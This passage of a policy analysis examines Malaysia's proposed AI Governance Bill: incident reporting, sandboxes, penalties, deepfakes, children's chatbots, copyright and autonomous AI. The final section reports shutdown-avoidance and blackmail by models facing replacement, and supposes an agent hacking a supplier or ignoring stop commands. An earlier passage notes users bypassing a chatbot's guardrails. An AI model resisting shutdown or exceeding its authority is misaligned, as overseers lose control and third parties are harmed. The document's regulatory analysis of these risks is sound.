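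The public could also complain through channels run by the authority. The patient's daughter could use one if the hospital said nothing, but she would first have to know that software had ranked her mother. The transparency principle might require the hospital to tell patients about the software, though neither law firm mentions a specific duty to do so.

After receiving a report or complaint, the authority would oversee an investigation. It could issue formal findings and recommend measures to prevent a repeat, and it would keep the technical record in a central repository. If a hospital in Penang reported a similar error a month later, the authority could connect the two cases and warn other hospitals. Gobind has given this as the main purpose of reporting. In February he said reporting would help the government identify threat patterns more quickly, particularly in deepfakes, and in November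 that it would help the government improve safeguards "from time to time", according to Xinhua.

Existing reporting channels complicate the process. If the faulty system had also exposed patients' records, the hospital might have to report a data breach under the Personal Data Protection Act. BSA says its members already report incidents under that Act, the Cyber Security Act and Bank Negara's rules, and fears they would have to report one event to several authorities under different criteria and deadlines. NAIO's paper partly answers this objection by proposing to integrate comparable sectoral systems rather than displace them. Gobind repeated the commitment in November and mentioned the Health Ministry, but only in connection with mental health, so the route for a triage error remains unclear. BSA wants the Bill to provide that a single report satisfies every overlapping duty, with the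 authorities sharing the information, which would give hospitals more certainty than NAIO's stated intention.

### Testing in a sandbox

The vendor might have found the fault earlier in a sandbox that imitated a working emergency department. Under NAIO's proposal, the authority could run a central sandbox, or sectoral leads with specialised expertise could run separate ones using existing facilities. A central sandbox would suit products used in many industries or in a sector whose regulator knows little about AI. For triage, a health regulator would be more likely to know which patients to include in the test. Bank Negara already has a sandbox for financial technology, so finance could adopt the sectoral approach quickly.

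The main attraction of a sandbox for companies is relief from the rules. Baker McKenzie says developers, start-ups and other businesses could experiment without immediately facing "the full weight of regulatory requirements", which may particularly help smaller firms. Neither law firm explains which requirements the authority could relax, for how long, or whether a company would have to meet all of them as soon as it left the sandbox. In July, NAIO was still asking the public how sandboxes should operate, what incentives they should offer and what safeguards they need.

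Bank Negara can relax its own rules for a bank, but it cannot waive the Personal Data Protection Act. Unless the Bill changes this, a company could enter a sandbox and still be bound by the rule it most wanted relief from. Any relief should have limits. A vendor that tests its system on old records could reasonably skip much of the paperwork, but patients in a test at a working emergency department need at least as much protection as any others. The vendor should still have to report near misses, since the test is meant to find them.

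### Penalties, compensation and appeals

Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat on 9 February 2026 that negligence could bring enforcement action under the Bill. According to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year*, he was referring to cases in which AI systems "are misused for fraudulent purposes or pose threats to national security". The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia summarises his remarks more broadly in its *Regional Round-Up* (2026), describing enforcement against negligence or misuse, "including" cases of fraud or security threats. The law firm's version could cover a vendor that carelessly ignored the fault in its triage system, but Free Malaysia Today's would not.

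The drafters may not have decided how much fault a penalty would require. In January, the deputy minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, listed intent and reasonable cause among the Bill's key focus areas and said that research was continuing, Malay Mail reported. Summaries of the July paper by Rahmat Lim & Partners and Baker McKenzie mention no fines or criminal offences, even for companies that build a banned system, ignore a direction or hide an incident. According to CyberPeace, the law firms asked for "harsher penalty ranges", which might imply that the paper contained penalty ranges, but CyberPeace gives no figures.

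Penalties could also discourage reporting. If the authority can fine a hospital based on its own report, the hospital's managers have a reason to hide near misses. Many aviation regulators deal with this by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes. The Bill could do the same for near misses and reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that conceal them.

A fine would not compensate an injured patient. In *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step, but more clarity needed*, the Medical Protection Society objects that the proposal does not cover legal liability when AI contributes to harm. The society, which supports more than 4,000 healthcare professionals in Malaysia, argues that a clinician should not automatically bear sole responsibility for a defective system. It wants developers, deployers and users to share liability according to their control over the system. Its argument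 is sound, although it has an interest in protecting its members. If the nurse had trusted the ranking and the woman had died, the nurse would have been the easiest person to blame, despite being the least able to fix the model.

Neither law firm mentions a right of appeal. A company could probably ask the High Court to review a direction, but judicial review mainly tests whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it understood the technology. A vendor ordered to withdraw its only product, or a family whose complaint the authority had rejected, would want someone with technical knowledge to reconsider the evidence. Respondents had a chance to propose an appeal tribunal when they answered NAIO's question about safeguards for the authority.

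### Developers outside Malaysia

These powers would be weakest against the foreign company that trained the triage model, which could ignore a demand for its records. CyberPeace notes that foreign companies follow the EU's AI Act partly because they want access to a very large market, and Malaysia has a smaller market to withhold.

The paper partly answers Edwin Lee and Partners' call for international cooperation by making technical cooperation part of the authority's safety function. That could help Malaysian officials obtain another country's test results, but it would not make a foreign court collect a Malaysian fine. The authority's most practical option would be to direct the hospital to stop using the system. The foreign company would lose a customer, but the hospital would also lose a tool it may depend on. If the Bill required foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint a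 representative in Malaysia, as the EU does for many such systems, the authority would at least have someone to send its directions to.

### Independent oversight and a public registry

Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025) sets the goal of AI systems that represent Malaysia's diverse society and safeguard fundamental rights. The public can judge whether systems meet that goal only if it knows where they are used. The proposed incident repository would record systems that had failed or nearly failed, and neither law firm says that the public could read it. A public registry could list every high-risk system in use, so the patient's daughter could find out, before anything went wrong, that the hospital used AI for triage.

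Independent oversight matters most when the government uses AI. The Health Ministry runs Malaysia's public hospitals and would be an obvious sectoral lead for healthcare. If the hospital in Johor Bahru were public, the ministry could be investigating its own emergency department. The Central AI Authority would oversee the investigation, but that would help only if it could publish findings that embarrassed a ministry. Its independence would depend on who can appoint and dismiss its leaders and who controls its budget. The Bill would also have to apply to the government. The Personal Data Protection Act exempts the federal and state governments, and a similar exemption in the Bill would prevent the authority from overseeing public hospitals.

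## Deepfakes, children's chatbots, copyright and autonomous AI

Ministers have said the Bill will help with deepfakes, children's chatbots, the use of copyrighted works to train AI, and systems that act against instructions. None of these appears by name in Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary of the July paper or in Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). The promises therefore depend on the paper's general rules or clauses the ministry has added since July.

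### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video made with an AI system. In February 2026, Bernama reported that Gobind had said Malaysia needed a strong legal framework to regulate AI-generated content and had presented the Bill as a response to deepfakes. By June he was describing a narrower role for the Bill. On 22 June, according to Bernama, the MP Wong Shu Qi asked whether it would explicitly address deepfake child sexual abuse material, impersonation and the sharing of intimate content without consent. Gobind replied that current laws already cover such misuse. He said the government would keep using those laws against people who misuse content, and the Bill would add a "preventive layer". The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* quotes him as saying that risks can arise earlier, for example in the choice of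 data, the training methods and the controls on access.

If a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, existing law can punish the student, but it does much less about a company that released the generator without considering this use. The Bill would require the company to assess the risk before release. The company might then remove nude images from the training data or block requests to alter photographs of real people.

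Gobind relied on three existing laws: the Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017, the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 and the Online Safety Act 2025. He said they allow action against people who produce, distribute or possess illegal material, even if AI created it. But Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to licensed online services, not their users. When a user reports child sexual abuse material or financial fraud, the service must immediately block it for 24 hours while it investigates. For other harmful content, the service must impose the same block within four hours of deciding not to dismiss the report. A sexual deepfake of an adult would probably fall under the four-hour rule.

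In January, the same regime automatically covered social media and messaging services only if they had at least eight million users in Malaysia. The firm thought a lower threshold would probably cover X.

A case involving Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, soon tested the other laws. Users had repeatedly used Grok to make sexual images of people, including women and minors, without their consent. The regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January and then temporarily blocked Grok, Marketing-Interactive reported. The regulator said the companies' proposal to rely on users' reports did not address the risks in the tool's design. The case is the best argument for adding a preventive law, because existing laws let Malaysia block a dangerous tool only after it had hurt people, and the block also affected everyone who used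 Grok honestly.

Nine days after Gobind's answer, the deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, said existing law was considered inadequate for manipulated content and for intimate images shared without consent, according to The Star's *New cybercrime law to tackle deepfakes, intimate images, says Zahid* (2026). He sounded less satisfied with existing law than Gobind, though Gobind had also said that existing laws could be "tightened and expanded". Zahid was promoting the Cybercrimes Bill, a separate measure that the upper house passed on 20 July.

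Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026) describes two offences that could apply to deepfakes. Sending fake audio or video that appears authentic, with intent to commit or facilitate a crime, could bring seven years in prison and a fine of RM500,000. Sharing intimate images, including altered ones, could bring five years, or seven if the sharer meant to humiliate, harm or threaten the victim. Neither offence was in force by mid-October, and the Home Ministry expected enforcement to begin in early 2027, according to The Star's *Cybercrime Act to be enforced in early 2027, says Home Ministry* (2026).

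A person who shares a fake video of a politician as a joke, without planning a crime, might not commit the first offence. But ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free expression group, warned that the government could use the law to censor people online. That risk would depend largely on what counts as the intended "crime", because Malaysia already prosecutes some online speech.

The AI Governance Bill's coverage of deepfakes depends on the July paper's list of harms. Deepfakes seldom kill or injure anyone, so, like other invasions of privacy, they fit best under contravention of a written law. A generator that readily produces illegal sexual images could be high-risk on that basis. If NAIO simply deleted "any written law", as BSA would accept, the Bill would lose its clearest basis for covering deepfakes.

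A misleading but lawful election video would not fit the list, even though Gobind has linked the legislation to elections. In November 2025 he told Parliament that the AI Act Development Committee's work would cover deepfakes and information manipulation ahead of the next general election, Bernama reported. In October 2026 he said the Bill would focus on impersonation and on false information that is hard to detect or trace to anyone responsible. A law that regulates AI systems could help by requiring generators to watermark their output so that software can later identify it. An MP asked about mandatory watermarks in the November session, but Gobind did not commit to them in his reported reply. He did say that the ministry was working with universities on an application to check whether photos and videos are authentic. Neither law firm mentions watermarking, though it would fit the July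 paper's transparency principle.

### Children's chatbots

The most specific promises concern children. In a written reply of 5 October 2026, Gobind said that chatbot developers would have to adopt "safety-by-design", building protections into a product from the start, as well as assess risks and filter content that could harm young people. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are machines. Kamarulzaman (2026), in *Govt wants laws to make AI chatbots safe for kids*, reported the reply and doubted whether such guardrails would work. Users had already bypassed those of a chatbot named after Anwar, from the Malaysian firm Zetrix AI, and made it say things it was not meant to say.

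That is a reason to keep filters and test them repeatedly, since a filter that a determined adult can defeat may still protect most children. A larger weakness may be the Bill's scope. The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026) describes the duties as applying to chatbots and applications "aimed at children". Many children use general assistants and companion apps that companies market to adults. If the Bill uses that wording, a company might avoid the duties by writing "18+" in its terms. A test of whether children are likely to use the product, like the one in Britain's online safety law, would be harder to evade.

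Filters also do little about emotional dependence. A companion chatbot's messages could be polite and still pressure a lonely twelve-year-old not to log off. Gobind addressed this on 24 November, telling Parliament about crisis protocols and mandatory response mechanisms for high-risk uses of AI. A crisis protocol for a companion chatbot would typically require it to recognise talk of suicide, stop any role-play and direct the user to a helpline or another person. Gobind mentioned help for distressed users, but the reports of his answer do not list any of these steps.

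The reports also differ on how firm the plan is. Xinhua reported that the government was working to develop the protocols. 中国侨网's *马来西亚拟加强AI陪伴类应用监管* (2026), a Chinese-language report from China News Service, cited local media as saying that the government was still studying whether it could make the protocols compulsory. The more cautious account seems more likely, because Gobind said that risk patterns found through monitoring would determine the mechanisms, so some monitoring would have to happen first.

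The Online Safety Act already requires licensed services to protect child users, but it is poorly suited to companion apps. Its removal rules deal with individual pieces of content, whereas a child can become dependent on a chatbot over hundreds of messages that are each harmless. A stand-alone companion app may also fall outside the licensing system. Gobind said that the government could use existing laws to protect minors. He also said that both developers and deployers might be liable for harmful AI content, which matches the July paper.

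That paper would support some of these promises better than others. If a chatbot might encourage a child to self-harm, the risk is bodily injury or death, so the developer would have to assess and reduce it. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine would fit the transparency principle. Emotional dependence does not clearly fit any of the four listed harms. The list is not exhaustive, so the drafters could add serious psychological harm. The Cybercrimes Bill offers a Malaysian model, since it treats an intention to cause psychological harm as a reason for a heavier penalty. With that addition, a developer would have to find out whether its product keeps children talking late into the night or discourages them from seeing friends.

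The government also plans to involve the Health Ministry on mental health and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry on social protection. Their work could matter as much as the Bill's wording, since a chatbot's referral to a helpline helps a child only if the helpline has staff to respond.

### Copyright

Deputy minister Wilson told the Dewan Rakyat in February 2026 that the Bill would not replace the Copyright Act 1987, which the national intellectual property agency, MyIPO, would continue to enforce. According to The Sun Daily's *AI governance bill mandates risk management and accountability* (2026), he said the Bill would instead require developers and users to manage the risk of unlicensed training data through risk assessments, transparency requirements, audits and compliance measures.

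On 24 February Anwar told Parliament that the Bill would address copyright problems arising from the use of protected works to train AI. He distinguished the works put into an AI system from its output, but said the Copyright Act already dealt with both, Twentytwo13 reported. The government had told MyIPO to monitor more actively. Anwar also said Malaysia must make the digital economy fair to local creators, according to The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026). The reports mention no licensing scheme or new right to payment, and neither politician said the Bill would settle when training without permission infringes copyright. That question would still fall under the 1987 Act, which gives owners control over copying but allows some copying as fair dealing.

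The Bill could still help creators if it required AI developers to list their training sources and allow audits. For example, a novelist in Kuching who suspects that a company trained a chatbot on her books needs evidence of copying to sue, but the company holds the records. Disclosure and audits might give her that evidence.

The July paper offers the novelist less than Wilson described, since neither law firm mentions copyright or audits of training data. The nearest provision is the data governance principle, which says developers must ensure that data is "properly sourced". But developers would only have to give this principle due regard, and the novelist would have no evident right to see the sources. Developers of high-risk systems would have to keep documentation, but it is unclear whether this must include their training sources. Giving MyIPO confidential access to a list of sources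 would let it check her suspicion and would partly meet BSA's objection to detailed disclosure.

Infringing copyright also contravenes a written law, so a chatbot that might reproduce song lyrics could be high-risk for the same reason as the invoice tool. If a company copied the novels in another country, that copying would probably not break Malaysian law, but a chatbot that gave Malaysian readers whole chapters might. Anwar's distinction therefore matters in practice, because Malaysia would find it easier to act on a foreign model's output than on its training.

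### Autonomous AI

Gobind raised the newest of these concerns, autonomous AI, on 28 October 2026, at the end of the budget debate on his ministry. He said the government recognised its risks, including systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, "as Anthropic has reported" (in translation from Malay). Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude models. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* does not identify the finding he meant. He may have been thinking of the company's experiments with simulated workplaces, in which some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

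He said these risks required stronger AI ethics and safety to protect national sovereignty. MY-AISafe, a code of AI ethics and the MY-AI Standards platform would support the Bill with guidance and testing. He also mentioned plans for a sovereign AI cloud to protect strategic national information, though where a country stores its data has little effect on whether an operator can control a model. He did not announce any specific duties for autonomous systems.

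Existing criminal law is poorly suited to harm caused by autonomous AI. A company might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to fix a software fault, and the agent might break into a supplier's computer to do it. The Cybercrimes Bill punishes people who intentionally gain access without authority, but the company would not have intended the break-in, and a court cannot try the agent. The supplier might sue for negligence, but it would have to show what reasonable care requires of someone who uses an agent. The AI Governance Bill's accountability principle would help because the company could not blame the agent.

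The general duties for high-risk systems could also prevent some failures. If a Malaysian power company used an agent to run part of the grid, it would have to assess whether the agent might keep running after a command to stop. Sensible controls would include limiting the equipment the agent can operate, recording its actions and giving staff a switch it cannot disable. If the agent kept running after a stop command but caused no damage, the company would have to report a near miss.

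These duties would be less effective for powerful general-purpose models. A developer who isn't building for a specific setting, such as a hospital or power grid, may judge the risk to be low, and the ban would not apply unless someone intended harm. Human oversight is also a weaker safeguard against a system that might evade its overseer.

Neither law firm describes a duty specific to the most capable models, such as testing them for deception or resistance to shutdown. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Malaysian Bill would generally not cover a model that a foreign company is still testing in its own laboratory, because nobody has yet placed it on the market or used it in Malaysia. The Bill would exempt autonomous weapons used solely for defence.

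In June Gobind had suggested earlier checks, saying that the government could "assess and scrutinise the resulting products before they are released". To make these checks mandatory, the Central AI Authority would need the power to demand test results and delay a release. The proposed rules by class of system offer a way to demand results. The authority could require developers of the most capable models to show, before offering them in Malaysia, how they tested them for resistance to shutdown. Since Malaysia would struggle to repeat every test itself, the authority could accept results from foreign safety institutes and have MY-AISafe check them.
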